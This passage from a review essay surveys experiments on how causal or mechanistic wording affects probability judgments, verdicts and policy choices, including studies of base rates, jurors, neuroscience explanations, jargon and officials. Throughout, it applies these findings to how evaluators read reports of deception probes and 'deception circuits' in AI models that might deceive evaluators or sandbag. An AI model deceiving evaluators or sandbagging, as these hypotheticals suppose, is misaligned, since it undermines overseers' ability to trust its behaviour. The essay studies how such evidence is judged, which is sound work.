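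This experiment adds a mechanism relevant to the question, but it also changes the numbers, since one version gives a single figure of 15% and the other gives 30% and 50%. McNair and Feeney removed that difference by using the same numbers in both versions of a mammogram problem. Of every 100 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive, as do 20 of the 90 women without cancer. So 8 of the 28 positive results, or about 29%, come from women with cancer. The causal version attributes the other 20 to benign cysts, and the standard version leaves them unexplained.

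McNair and Feeney found a smaller and less consistent benefit. In their first experiment, 64 people solved eight problems of this kind while holding patterns of dots in memory. Supplying a cause did not produce more correct answers, though it roughly halved the number of answers that ignored the base rate. In a follow-up with 40 people, accuracy was 25% with a cause and 22% without. When McNair and Feeney then dropped the memory task and gave four problems to 100 people, supplying a cause raised the average number of approximately correct answers from 0.82 to 1.56. Among participants who had to produce their own answers instead of choosing from a list, 24% of answers were approximately correct with a cause and 11% without. Supplying a cause also helped in a third experiment, whether the causal version used Krynski and Tenenbaum's more detailed numbers or the simpler ones. So a relevant cause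 can help people reason about statistics, but most participants in these experiments still got the problems wrong.

A cause can also affect how people interpret repeated evidence. *The role of causal models in multiple judgments under uncertainty* (Hayes, Hawkins and colleagues, 2014) found that people's probability estimates were more stable across several observations when the false positives had a causal explanation. This can be sensible, because if a cyst produced a woman's first positive mammogram, it will probably produce another, so a second positive result is little further evidence of cancer. A false alarm that happened by chance would be less likely to recur. Similarly, if a deception probe fires on a model's odd phrasing, running it ten more times would mostly give more evidence of the odd phrasing rather than of deception.

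Konuk, Navarre and Mascarenhas (2024), in *Effects of causal structure and evidential impact on probabilistic reasoning*, object that mentioning cysts does more than supply a cause. It also gives people a rival hypothesis that the test result supports, because a positive mammogram is strong evidence that a woman has a cyst but is not evidence that she is free of cancer. Someone who judges hypotheses by how strongly the evidence favors them, without thinking about causes, would also find cancer less likely. The researchers call this strength of support evidential impact, and the likelihood ratio is one measure of it.

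To separate the two explanations, they invented a Mesopotamian village that holds a yearly parade. The village chooses 100 men to take part, and 50 of those become Leaders, who wear red masks. Participants had to estimate the probability that a man in a red mask was a Youth and not an Elder. The numbers always made the answer 60%, but the Youths owed their majority to a different stage of the selection in each version:

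| Version | Chosen for the parade | Became Leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Youths ahead because of the base rate | 70 Youths, 30 Elders | 30 of the Youths, 20 of the Elders |
| Youths ahead because of the evidence | 40 Youths, 60 Elders | 30 of the Youths, 20 of the Elders |

The researchers separately varied whether age caused each result. At the first stage, a priestess either favored one age group or had a blindfolded child draw names from a chalice. A man became a Leader either if he planted a dart in a bull's back, which one age group did better, or if the bull didn't trample a staff bearing his name. A diagram showed how many men of each age got through, so participants could find the answer by counting.

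The 352 people in the analysis gave higher estimates for Youths when the evidence favored Youths than when the base rate did, so they were giving the evidence too much weight. Giving the base rate a cause had no significant effect on accuracy. Giving the evidence a cause led people to rely on it even more and made their answers less accurate. These results conflict with Krynski and Tenenbaum's account, which predicts that people do best when both the base rate and the evidence have a causal explanation.

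This version of an added mechanism resembles the AI case more closely than the mammogram problem does, because a causal write-up of a probe result usually attaches the cause to the evidence. In the earlier example, an alarm from the probe should raise the probability of deception only to 31%, but a reader who neglects the base rate will give a figure closer to 80%. If Konuk and colleagues' result carries over, describing the probe as detecting a deception circuit would push readers' estimates higher still, and explaining why one model in ten is deceptive would do little to lower them.

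### Equal probabilities, different verdicts

These experiments all asked for a probability. Gary Wells (1992), in *Naked Statistical Evidence of Liability*, also asked mock jurors for a verdict. Tripp (2010), in *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability*, reproduces two versions of Wells's case, a variation on the blue bus puzzle. Mrs. Prob is suing the Blue Bus Company because a bus ran over her dog. She is colorblind and can't say what color the bus was, and the only other company that uses the road is the Grey Bus Company.

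In one version, an investigator compares the tire tracks with each company's ten buses, and the tracks match eight Blue buses and two Grey ones. In the other, an attendant at a weigh station ten minutes down the road wrote "blue bus" in his log ten minutes before the accident. His entries are right 80% of the time for buses of either color. If the two companies were equally likely to be responsible beforehand, the evidence in both versions makes it 80% likely that the Blue Bus Company was responsible.

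Jurors agreed that the probability was well above the 50% that a civil case requires, whichever version they read, but those who read about the tire tracks were much less willing to find the company liable. *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* (Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé, 1999) describes the contrast as one between an 80% chance that the defendant did something and 80% reliable evidence that it did. As Sloman recounts, Wells also told undergraduates and experienced judges what proportion of the buses passing the scene belonged to one company. Despite the judges' legal training, both groups used this figure to estimate the probability of guilt but considered it irrelevant to the verdict.

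Wells changed the design by using different kinds of evidence, tire tracks and a logbook, neither of which explains how the accident happened. Jurors were reluctant to rely on the tracks even though the bus that hit the dog left them, which gives them the kind of connection that Thomson asks for. This is also a problem for the view that people discount statistics only because statistics lack a causal link to the event.

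Wells's explanation was that evidence sways a verdict only if believing the verdict would change what a person believes about the evidence. A juror who decides that a Grey bus killed the dog must also conclude that the attendant's log was probably wrong, but can still believe that the tracks match eight Blue buses. This explanation resembles the idea of sensitivity that Enoch and colleagues apply to the blue bus puzzle. However, Tripp reports that experiments by Niedermeier and colleagues contradicted Wells's explanation.

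Niedermeier and colleagues tested several other explanations. Jurors accepted a computer program's conclusion as readily as a witness's, which counts against the explanation that people prefer to rely on human judgment. It also made no significant difference whether a witness stated outright that the Blue Bus Company was responsible. The best-supported explanation was that jurors hesitate when they can easily imagine the defendant's innocence, but direct measures of what jurors imagined accounted for only part of the effect. Sykes and Johnson (1999) suggested that verdicts depend on how surprised jurors would be to learn that the less likely company was responsible. Expected surprise helped to explain verdicts when a witness said he believed the Blue Bus Company had done it, but not when jurors had only the statistics.

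Whatever the explanation, these experiments show that people can judge something equally likely and still act differently. A juror's verdict depends not only on how likely the claim seems but also on whether the juror considers the evidence good enough to hold someone responsible. Causal wording could likewise affect a decision without affecting the belief behind it. An official might put the probability of deception at 31% after reading either write-up of the probe result, yet delay the model's release only after reading the one about a deception circuit. A study that measured only probabilities would find no framing effect, while one that measured only decisions would find an effect but might lead researchers to conclude wrongly that the causal wording had made deception seem more likely. Alvarez-Vargas and colleagues measured neither probabilities nor decisions in their test of reworded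 abstracts.

### Mechanisms as explanations and as arguments

People also look for mechanisms without prompting. In *The Role of Covariation versus Mechanism Information in Causal Attribution*, Ahn and colleagues (1995) studied what people want to know when they try to explain an event. People mostly looked for a process that could have produced the event on that occasion, rather than for covariation, meaning factors that tend to be present when the event occurs and absent when it doesn't. Someone explaining a car crash this way would be more interested in whether the driver was drunk or the brakes had failed than in how often other drivers crash on the same road.

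This research is about what people ask for, not how they respond to different reports, so it makes none of the three comparisons. It does suggest that many readers will want more than a statistical write-up. Their preference is partly reasonable, because a correlation across many cases can't settle what happened in one of them. But the record of other cases matters most if the question is how often drivers crash on that road, or how often models like this one deceive their evaluators.

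Experiments on whether causal arguments persuade people better than statistics have had mixed results. Slusher and Anderson (1996), in *Using Causal Persuasive Arguments to Change Beliefs and Teach New Information*, tried to convince people that casual contact doesn't spread AIDS. An argument that explained why it doesn't was more effective than statistical evidence. This may be because people who feared casual contact could already imagine how it might transmit the disease, and only the explanation gave them a different account of how the virus spreads.

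Hoeken (2001) found the reverse in *Anecdotal, Statistical, and Causal Evidence*. His readers saw a claim that a planned cultural center would make a profit, supported by an anecdote, statistics about similar centers, or a causal explanation. The statistics were more convincing than the anecdote or the explanation. The difference in topic might matter, because most people don't know in advance how a cultural center makes or loses money. An explanation therefore has no misconception to correct, and the record of other centers is directly relevant.

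In both experiments, the causal argument and the statistics were different pieces of evidence rather than two wordings of the same evidence. The causal version adds a mechanism but omits the numbers. A reader who prefers one version may be responding to the causal content, or may just find that version the better argument.

The same difficulty affects *Persuading climate skeptics with facts* (Kim and Liu, 2024), a preregistered survey experiment with 3,007 Americans that paid particular attention to Republicans. Some participants read a fairly detailed account of why scientists have concluded that human activity causes climate change, while others read that 97% of climate scientists agree that it does. Both messages noticeably increased belief in human-caused climate change, the causal account slightly more. Attitudes toward climate policies did not show the same pattern, which is a further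 sign that evidence can change what people believe without equally changing what they want done.

The 97% figure is a statistic about scientists, not the climate, and it persuades only people who trust those scientists. Many skeptics don't, which is partly why Kim and Liu chose the comparison. Their result is therefore better evidence on how explaining a conclusion compares with citing experts than on how causal framing compares with statistical framing. A closer match in AI safety would be choosing between telling legislators how a model sandbags and telling them that most researchers believe it does.

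Mechanisms can also make people more skeptical. *Acceptance of anomalous research findings* found that when studies reported a benefit from an implausible treatment, explaining why the treatment was implausible reduced belief in the result. Similarly, a developer who explains how contorted phrasing can set off a deception probe would probably make readers less worried by the alarm.

### Causal stories about data that people can see

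In most of these experiments, people had to take the evidence on trust, and a causal claim may then be a reasonable hint about facts they can't see. Economists have removed that excuse by showing people the whole dataset along with the story. In Charles and Kendall (2025), *Causal Narratives*, participants chose how often to play Blue instead of Green, and earned more when an outcome was ON. The data also recorded whether a certain symbol had appeared. In one dataset, these four combinations were equally common:

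| Choice | Symbol | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | Present | ON |
| Blue | Absent | OFF |
| Green | Absent | ON |
| Green | Absent | OFF |

The outcome is ON half the time after Blue and half the time after Green, so the choice makes no difference. Participants then read advice to choose Blue more often because the symbol appears only after Blue and the outcome is always ON when the symbol appears. Both observations are true, and together they suggest that Blue produces the symbol and the symbol turns the outcome ON.

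Someone who believes in this chain will combine the numbers as follows. Blue produces the symbol half the time, and the outcome is then certain to be ON. When the symbol is absent, the outcome is ON in one case out of three. Green never produces the symbol. The apparent chances are therefore

after Blue: ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓ = ⅔

after Green: 1 × ⅓ = ⅓

The mistake is using ⅓ for both choices. That figure averages all the rows without the symbol, but in those rows the outcome is never ON after Blue and is ON half the time after Green. With the correct figures, both totals come to one half.

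Moving away from an even split between Blue and Green carried a penalty, so the best policy was to play Blue 50% of the time. Someone who fully believed the chain story would play it 75% of the time. Among 1,527 people online, the chain story moved choices toward Blue, as the theory predicted. Results were similar in a laboratory with 103 university students, over two-thirds of them graduate students. A different causal story about the same data moved choices toward Green. The chain story swayed many people even when Blue made things worse, in datasets where the outcome was ON a third of the time after Blue and two-thirds of the time after Green.

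The story came with a recommendation, so some people may simply have followed the advice. Charles and Kendall checked for this by presenting the chain story with a dataset that it plainly didn't fit. Almost half of the online participants (724 of 1,527) still followed it, and one analysis left them out. Charles and Kendall conclude that neither inattention nor a wish to please the experimenters can explain the effect.

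Of the experiments on lay people, this one comes closest to showing that causal framing has an undue influence, because it adds a causal story to unchanged data and participants could have checked the story by counting rows. Charles and Kendall would object to calling this a comparison of two framings of the same information. They argue that causal and non-causal narratives never carry the same information, because each implies a different model of the world. The causal story does claim more, as "drives" does, but here the data showed that the extra claim was false.

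Many participants had moved away from an even split before they read any advice, apparently because they had inferred causes from the correlations themselves, so leaving the story out would not have solved the problem. When Charles and Kendall asked people to write advice for future participants, about half of the messages described a causal relationship that didn't exist, and about 15% closely matched the chain story. The people who wrote these messages made poor choices themselves and unintentionally misled those who received their advice. An evaluator who sends colleagues a bare table of correlations can't assume that they will read it only as correlations or pass it on in the same form.

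When participants read two stories that pointed in opposite directions, their choices fell, on average, between those each story produced alone. In a follow-up, 92% gave both stories some chance of being true. This suggests that a causal claim distorts readers' judgment less when they also see a rival one, even if they can't tell which is right.

Ambuehl and Thysen (2024), in *Choosing between Causal Interpretations*, tested whether people can tell which causal account fits the data. They showed participants two or three causal diagrams, offered as explanations of the same correlations. Each diagram came with a recommended action and the payoff to expect if the diagram was correct. The correlations were enough to rule out the wrong diagrams. Close to 40% of university students consistently chose the right one, compared with 5% of a sample of the US public. Getting members of the public to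 look at the data more often did not raise their figure. Over 40% of them chose the diagram with the highest predicted payoff, and about 40% chose the one with the least costly recommended action. The experiment shows that most people are poor at checking a causal account against data, but it doesn't compare causal with statistical framing, because every option included a causal account.

Students with a graduate degree, a scientific or technical major or more knowledge of causal inference were more likely to choose correctly. Safety researchers would presumably do better than the general public for the same reasons, while officials without that training might not. Still, 23% of the students tended to prefer the more complex diagram regardless of the data, while 10% tended to prefer the simpler one. Ambuehl and Thysen don't regard this as foolish, because a simpler diagram leaves out possible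 causal links, and someone unsure whether those links are absent may feel safer keeping them in. The same caution could make a detailed account of a circuit more attractive than a plain one, even if nobody has tested the details.

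## Experiments that add an irrelevant mechanism

The benign cysts that McNair and Feeney told people about did explain the false alarms, but other psychologists have added details that explain nothing. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues reported that people rate an explanation of human behavior more highly when it mentions the brain, even if the mention is irrelevant. They called this the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations. Their experiments add a mechanism, or something that sounds like one, without changing the finding to be explained. Neuroscientists had agreed that the additions did not help explain the findings, so it is hard to defend the higher ratings as a response to better evidence.

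### Good and circular explanations

Weisberg's team used 18 psychological findings. One of them, the "curse of knowledge", is that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. Someone who knows that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might guess that 80% of people know this when only 50% do. Each finding had a good explanation, which gave a reason for it, and a circular one, which only restated it. Both came with and without a reference to the brain, making a 2 × 2 design. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, print a lightly edited version of the four explanations for the curse of knowledge:

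| Explanation | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good | People have "trouble switching their point of view" and project their own knowledge onto others | The same reason, plus a sentence about the brain |
| Circular | People "make more mistakes when they have to judge the knowledge of others" | The same restatement, plus the same sentence about the brain |

The extra sentence cites brain scans and attributes the curse of knowledge to "the frontal lobe brain circuitry, known to be involved in self-knowledge". It doesn't explain how activity there would lead anyone to overestimate what others know. It also treats a correlation as a cause, because a scan can show that a region is active during a task but not that the activity produces the mistake. An author who calls a probe's signal a "deception circuit" makes much the same mistakes.

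The team tested 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations to the circular ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of circular explanations, but not the experts'. The experts found good explanations less satisfying when they included the irrelevant neuroscience.

The students' result suggests that a little training may not protect readers, although 22 people is a very small sample. Racine, Sattler and Escande (2017), in *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction*, describe the experts as people who held, were working toward or were about to start advanced degrees in cognitive neuroscience or cognitive psychology, so not all of them were senior scientists. If the same pattern holds for AI, an empty reference to a circuit should do little to impress researchers who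 study model internals, but it might impress officials who have taken a short course on the subject as much as it impresses novices.

### What later experiments found

Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) repeated the test of circular explanations five times, with 797 people in total, in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*. In all five, the explanations got higher average ratings when they included neuroscience. Across these experiments and the original data, the difference was 0.40 points on a seven-point scale.

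Adding pictures has had much less effect than adding text. McCabe and Castel reported in 2008 that people agreed more with a news article when a brain image appeared beside it. The article was about using brain scans to detect lies, which is close to what a deception probe is for. Michael and colleagues ran ten more experiments with 1,971 people. With the original results included, the image raised agreement by 0.07 points on a four-point scale, compared with 0.26 in the original study. The image may have added little because the article already described neuroscience in words. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* reports an experiment by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues that supports this reading. Irrelevant text made explanations more appealing, and adding an image to the text had no further effect. Someone worried about undue influence in AI reports should probably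 check the prose before the diagrams.

Väth and colleagues have more mixed results for text. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students at the University of Göttingen each rated one of the four explanations of the curse of knowledge, on a scale from −2 to 2. These were their average ratings:

| Explanation | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.83 | 0.28 |
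| Circular | −0.04 | 0.07 |

Adding neuroscience made the good explanation less satisfying and barely changed ratings of the circular one. The results varied a lot between years, and the pattern became stable only after about 400 students had taken part. The results also concern a single finding, and the team didn't fit a statistical model to them.

The classroom results prompted a preregistered online study, in which 430 people rated explanations of up to four of the 18 findings. This time, adding neuroscience raised ratings among people with less expertise, and the effect shrank as expertise increased. Experts rated circular explanations lower when the explanations included neuroscience. The study's scale of expertise runs from having no high school diploma to being a postdoc, lecturer or professor in neuroscience or a related field. It mixes general education with knowledge of the brain,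 so the result doesn't show which of the two reduces the effect.

People who resist irrelevant neuroscience can still fail to recognize an empty explanation. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and circular ones 0.20, a gap that Väth and colleagues found surprisingly small. Some experts with years in academia gave circular explanations a 2 or a 3.

A larger study suggests that expertise protects people mainly within their own field. In *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019), Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor recruited 580 people with graduate training in philosophy or one of six sciences. These experts rated good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66, a sharper distinction than lay people usually make. But irrelevant neuroscience still swayed scientists from other fields. AI safety researchers include people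 who train probes, write evaluations or study regulation, and on this evidence only those who train probes should expect their expertise to protect them much when they read about circuits.

Bennett and McLaughlin (2024) combined 60 experiments from 28 publications in a meta-analysis and, as Väth and colleagues recount, found a mild but highly significant effect on lay people. Adding neuroscience raised ratings of satisfaction, quality and perceived understanding by 0.28 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 61st percentile. It raised ratings of how convincing the material was by only 0.09 standard deviations, enough to reach about the 54th percentile. Bennett and McLaughlin noticed this difference only after looking at the data, so it needs testing on new data. They also found signs that small studies with null results had gone unpublished,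 which would mean the true effects are smaller than these estimates.

The difference matters because an evaluator must judge whether a model is deceptive, not how satisfying the explanation is. The greater danger may be a false sense of understanding, which could lead an official to stop asking questions.

### A taste for smaller parts

Whether these results apply to AI depends partly on why people like explanations that mention the brain. If the reason is peculiar to minds and brains, mentioning circuits in a neural network might not have the same appeal. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor, 2018) describes one such reason. Many people may assume that the mind is separate from the brain, and so find it surprising, and therefore interesting, that a mental process happens in the brain. Hardly anyone would be surprised to learn that a language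 model's behavior comes from computation inside it.

The main rival account is that people like reductive explanations, which refer to smaller parts or more fundamental processes, whatever the subject. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, ordered six sciences from least to most basic: social science, psychology, neuroscience, biology, chemistry and physics. To explanations in each science, they added irrelevant information from the next more basic one. For example, male anole lizards bob their heads faster when another male is nearby. A good explanation is that they are defending their territory, and a bad one is that head-bobbing is common in the mating season. The reductive version of each adds that aggressive behavior goes with higher levels of testosterone. The versions were almost equal in length, so readers could not simply have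 been rewarding longer answers.

Across 259 people, reductive explanations averaged 1.26 and the others 1.04 on a scale from −3 to 3. The quality of the explanation mattered far more, with good explanations averaging 1.76 and bad ones 0.53. People preferred reductive explanations in five of the six sciences, but the difference was statistically significant on its own only in psychology, where the added information was neuroscience. In social science, people rated explanations lower when they included added psychology. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that people generally prefer reductive explanations and are somewhat more drawn to neuroscience. The social science result fits that conclusion poorly, and they suggest that people may have a low opinion of psychology.

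*Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments that tried to repeat the result with similar and sometimes identical materials, and did not reproduce it. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the effect may be weaker than psychologists thought, or may be changing over time. *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, records another failed replication by Boyce and colleagues (2023). That replication is less informative because it also found no significant preference for good explanations over bad ones, which was a particularly strong effect in the original study. Its sample or procedure may have made the ratings too noisy to show much. Even so, the general account, which would carry over most directly from brains to AI circuits,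 now has little support.

### Words that seem to fill a gap

Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, offer a more promising account, based on nine preregistered experiments with 6,698 people. They propose that readers notice when an explanation has a gap and assume that a technical term fills it. Suppose someone reads that burning scented candles can lead to bladder cancer, with no explanation of how. If the sentence adds that the candles change "base excision repair mechanisms", a reader who has never heard of these may assume they are the missing connection.

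The results fit this proposal well. Adding jargon made circular explanations more satisfying, by 0.68 points in the first experiment, but had no detectable effect on explanations that already set out each step. People also reported fewer gaps in circular explanations that contained jargon. The effect persisted when the researchers made up the technical words, so readers cannot have been learning anything from them. Jargon also made the explanation's source seem more expert, but it did so for circular and complete explanations alike, so deference to experts doesn't explain why only the circular ones became more satisfying.

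The readers' assumption was reasonable, because scientists usually do have something in mind when they use a technical term. The term therefore leaks information, in Sher and McKenzie's sense, even to a reader who doesn't understand it. The assumption is wrong when the author knows of no connection, as with the invented words.

Cruz and Lombrozo also found that the effect shrank when people tried to write their own explanation of the phenomenon. Their satisfaction with the jargon-filled circular version fell by 0.42 points, while their satisfaction with the plain circular version rose slightly. Answering a follow-up question about the missing step also reduced the effect. A reviewer could do the same with a safety report by trying to write down how the "deception circuit" lowers the model's score. For the 200 runs in the running example, the reviewer could write only that the circuit is active.

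### Neuroscience with an unwelcome conclusion

The experiments so far mostly used findings that few readers care about. For *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, Scurich and Shniderman (2014) chose findings about the death penalty and abortion. They expected motivated reasoning, the tendency to accept evidence for what one already believes and look for flaws in evidence against it.

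In the first experiment, 150 Americans read a newspaper article about a fictional study in which violent offenders watched a video of either an execution or an inmate in solitary confinement, and then had a brain scan. In one version, the two groups differed in prefrontal activity, and the lead scientist concluded that the death penalty deters crime. In the other, they didn't differ, and he concluded that it does not. Supporters of the death penalty rated the study's quality higher when it found a deterrent effect, and opponents rated it higher when it found none. The second experiment, with 149 people, used a fictional study that used scans to test whether fetuses feel pain, and the effect was stronger. Opponents of abortion thought well of the neuroscience when the scans detected pain, and supporters of abortion rights did when they didn't.

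The death penalty study was weak whichever way it came out, since brain activity after a video is very little evidence of whether executions prevent murders. An even-handed reader would have rated both versions poorly, even though it can be reasonable to suspect a flaw in a study whose result contradicts good earlier evidence.

Scurich and Shniderman put neuroscience in every version, so they did not test whether it persuades people more than other evidence does. Their account therefore limits the seductive allure of neuroscience but does not contradict it. Neuroscience might make a dull explanation more satisfying without persuading anyone who dislikes the conclusion. In the second experiment, a pro-life figure commented on the finding of pain and a pro-choice figure on the finding of no pain, so readers may have been reacting partly to the speaker.

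People who follow AI often have firm views on whether models scheme. Someone who expects deception might take a report of a deception circuit as confirmation, while a skeptic might check it for mistakes more closely than they would a table of deception rates. If causal wording pushed the two groups in opposite directions, an experiment that averaged them could find no effect. Researchers would need to ask participants for their views beforehand to detect these opposing effects.

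### A biological cause in the courtroom

Most of this research uses students or people recruited online, but Aspinwall, Brown and Tabery (2012), in *The double-edged sword*, tested 181 US state trial judges. The judges read about a hypothetical man convicted of a brutal aggravated battery (Science News, *Psychopaths get time off for bad brains*). Every file identified him as a psychopath, and half of the files added scientific evidence that his psychopathy had a genetic cause (Stanford Law School, *How Genetic Explanations for Violent Behavior Influence Criminal Sentencing*).

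*The mis-use of Science* (Bownds, 2012) reports the results. The average sentence was 13.93 years without the biological evidence and 12.83 years with it, a reduction of about 13 months, or 8%. The share of judges who listed mitigating factors rose from 29.7% to 47.8%. Judges who read the biological evidence also treated the man's psychopathy as less of a reason for a harsh sentence.

This mechanism was not plainly irrelevant, unlike the frontal lobes in the curse of knowledge. A judge might reasonably hold someone less responsible if his genes made violence harder to resist. But every personality has biological causes, and a judge who already had the diagnosis may have learned little about how much control the man had. The experiment can't settle that dispute, but it does show that a mechanism can change an experienced official's decision when nobody disputes the underlying behavior, since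 the man had already been convicted. Wells's jurors similarly gave different verdicts on evidence they considered equally probable.

A biological cause could also have led to longer sentences, since a man whose violence is built in may seem more dangerous. The "double-edged sword" of the title refers to these opposing effects. *Reconciling the opposing effects of neurobiological evidence on criminal sentencing judgments* (2019) notes that clear evidence of both effects has been hard to find, perhaps because most studies use a single measure that can't separate different motives for punishment. A mechanism in a safety report could have opposing effects too. An official who reads about a deception circuit might block the model because they think it can't be fixed, or approve it because they expect the developer to remove the circuit.

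The public may respond less than the judges did. Racine and colleagues gave 2,378 Germans a text about the neurobiology of addiction, a brain image, both or neither, and then asked how much free will addicted people have. Text and image together lowered ratings of how freely people addicted to cocaine act, but the effects were modest. Education and knowledge of neuroscience influenced the answers more than the text or image did.

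### Brain talk and circuit talk

A reference to a circuit in an AI model resembles a reference to a brain region. Both describe processes underlying behavior in terms that most readers can't check, and both can make the location of some activity look like a cause of the behavior. Cruz and Lombrozo's account suggests that this resemblance matters, because their effect requires only an incomplete explanation and an unfamiliar term. An LLM auditor may also cite internal evidence that is irrelevant to the behavior it is investigating.

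But psychologists chose the neuroscience in these experiments because it was irrelevant, whereas the inner workings of a model are often relevant. A reader who is more worried after hearing about a circuit may be responding to good evidence, and the neuroscience experiments don't measure how often that happens. A closer equivalent would be a report that named a layer or a group of units without giving any reason to connect it with deception.

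Ablation is also much easier in a neural network than in a human brain. A reader therefore has more reason to assume that someone ran a suitable experiment when told that "the circuit drives the behavior" than when told that the frontal lobes cause the curse of knowledge.

The analogy is probably least reliable for experts. Neuroscientists could dismiss the sentence about the frontal lobes because they knew what information it would need to include to explain anything. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have similar general knowledge, but a circuit in a new model may be familiar only to the team that found it. An outside specialist who can't inspect the model has to decide how far to trust that team, and may be closer to a novice's position than the experiments on neuroscientists suggest.

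## Experiments on policymakers

Most officials who deal with AI safety are outsiders too, because they can neither inspect a model nor repeat a developer's tests. Researchers have run many experiments on how officials weigh evidence, but none of the ones comparing causal with correlational evidence is about AI. In most of these, some officials read about a randomized experiment and others about a correlation, in fields such as housing, education or health. These experiments therefore test whether officials care how researchers reached a result, not whether a causal verb sways them.

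### What local officials recommend

The most detailed of these experiments comes from the People Lab, a research group at Harvard. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) surveyed 1,713 employees of US cities and counties in November 2025. Each participant imagined working for a fictional city and saw four tables. Each table compared two invented programs, for example programs to reduce evictions, on 15 features such as cost, results and evaluation method. Participants then said which program, if either, they would recommend. In this design, called a conjoint experiment, the researchers set the features at random so they could measure how much each one changed the chance of a recommendation.

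| Comparison between programs | Change in chance of recommendation |
|---|---|
| Large effect rather than none | 28 percentage points |
| Favorable rather than unfavorable politics | 8.9 |
| Low rather than high cost | 5.7 |
| Statistically significant result rather than insignificant | 4.2 |
| 5,000 people in the evaluation rather than 20 | 3.2 |
| Randomized experiment rather than focus group | 2.2 (not significant) |

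The last row compares very different methods. In the housing tables, the focus group was a guided discussion that collected participants' eviction rates and opinions. The randomized experiment compared renters selected at random for the program with similar renters who were not selected. Some tables instead described a correlational study, which compared renters who chose to join the program with renters who chose not to.

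The 2.2 points alone are not evidence that officials ignored the method. A better method should make a good result more persuasive and a null or harmful result more discouraging. The tables combined every method with every kind of result, so these two responses could have canceled out in the average. In a more telling test, Spohn and colleagues found that officials gave large effects about the same weight whether they came from a randomized experiment or another method. Information overload doesn't seem to explain this, because in pilot studies tables with fewer than 10 features and tables with more than 20 led to similar choices.

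Spohn and colleagues suggest that a halo effect may be part of the explanation. Participants rated a program's evaluation as more trustworthy when it reported a large effect than when it reported none, although nothing else differed on average. The difference was 0.33 standard deviations, enough to move an evaluation from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. Participants also rated large effects as 0.17 standard deviations more likely to hold elsewhere. This is partly reasonable, since a minor flaw in a study can't easily produce a large difference. But if renters who sign up for a program differ greatly from those who don't, a correlational study could report a large effect even when the program does nothing.

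Some tables in the experiment also included a theory of change, an account of how a program is supposed to produce its results. This apparently mattered least of the 14 features that Spohn and colleagues ranked, just behind the evaluation method. The ranking slightly understates its importance, because it is based on the gap between a feature's most and least popular versions, which tends to be smaller when a feature has only two versions.

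The texts also explained little. One read, "Legal aid programs supply trained attorneys and caseworkers who represent tenants during eviction hearings." This describes the program but not how it prevents evictions, for instance by helping tenants raise defenses they didn't know they had. Most readers could have guessed what the text said from the program's name, "Free legal counsel in eviction court". The result is therefore weak evidence about how officials would respond to a real explanation of a mechanism, such as a step-by-step account of how a circuit suppresses correct answers. It does give some reason to doubt that officials will be impressed merely because a report contains a section on how something works.

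How a result was expressed made more difference than how the evaluation had produced it. In the housing scenario, the fictional city's eviction rate was 6% and the standard deviation across cities of its size was 3 percentage points, so a fall of half a standard deviation was the same as a fall of 1.5 percentage points, or 25%. Participants had the figures to convert between these measures, but they were over 10 percentage points more likely to recommend a program with a large effect when the table gave the percentage change than when it gave either of the other two. All three wordings accurately describe the same evidence, though all are statistical. Changing how the tables expressed costs had little effect.

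All the examples that Spohn and colleagues give state the results in statistical language. The tables report that the eviction rate among program participants "was" lower, never that the program lowered it, even when the evaluation was a randomized experiment. Spohn and colleagues' subjects had to work out from the method whether the program caused the difference. Their study shows that the subjects mostly didn't, but not what they would have done if the tables had stated the causal conclusion.

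Only 0.7% of the people the researchers emailed took part. Almost four in five participants were frontline staff or lower-level managers, and 2.5% were elected. People who trusted scientists more, had more research experience or understood the tables better seemed to pay more attention to the method, but almost none of these differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

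### Trials against correlations

In the People Lab's experiment, the results may have distracted participants from the methods. Nakajima (2021), in *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*, avoided this by leaving the results out. She asked each of 2,079 employees of state and local education agencies in the US to choose the more useful of two studies of charter schools, five times. Some studies compared students at charter schools with students at traditional public schools. Others were randomized experiments that compared students who had won a place at a charter school in a lottery with those who had lost.

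Officials chose the lottery study only 1.4 percentage points more often, a difference that was not statistically significant. With a sample this large, a true preference of more than about three points is unlikely. Officials clearly preferred larger studies, choosing one of 2,000 students 10.9 points more often than one of 500, and one at ten sites 14 points more often than one at a single site. They also preferred studies of places like their own.

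This indifference is surprising because the federal law guiding education officials ranks experiments as the strongest evidence. About three-quarters of the participants also answered a test question about random assignment correctly. Nakajima suggests that some of them knew the term but didn't recognize the value of random assignment when they read about a lottery. The preference for the lottery study was 1.3 points higher for each additional correct answer on an 11-question test of scientific reasoning, which fits her suggestion.

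Telling officials that a study is a randomized controlled trial (RCT) doesn't seem to make it more persuasive. Center for Global Development's *A Poll of Education Officials in 35 Countries* reports a survey of over 900 senior officials in low- and middle-income countries. They guessed the effect of a real program of scripted lessons, learned what effect a study had found, and then predicted the effect in their own country. The study was always an RCT, but the researchers told only some officials this. The label had no effect on whether officials moved their estimates toward the study's result, while a sample of 800 schools instead of 50 made them about 15% more likely to do so.

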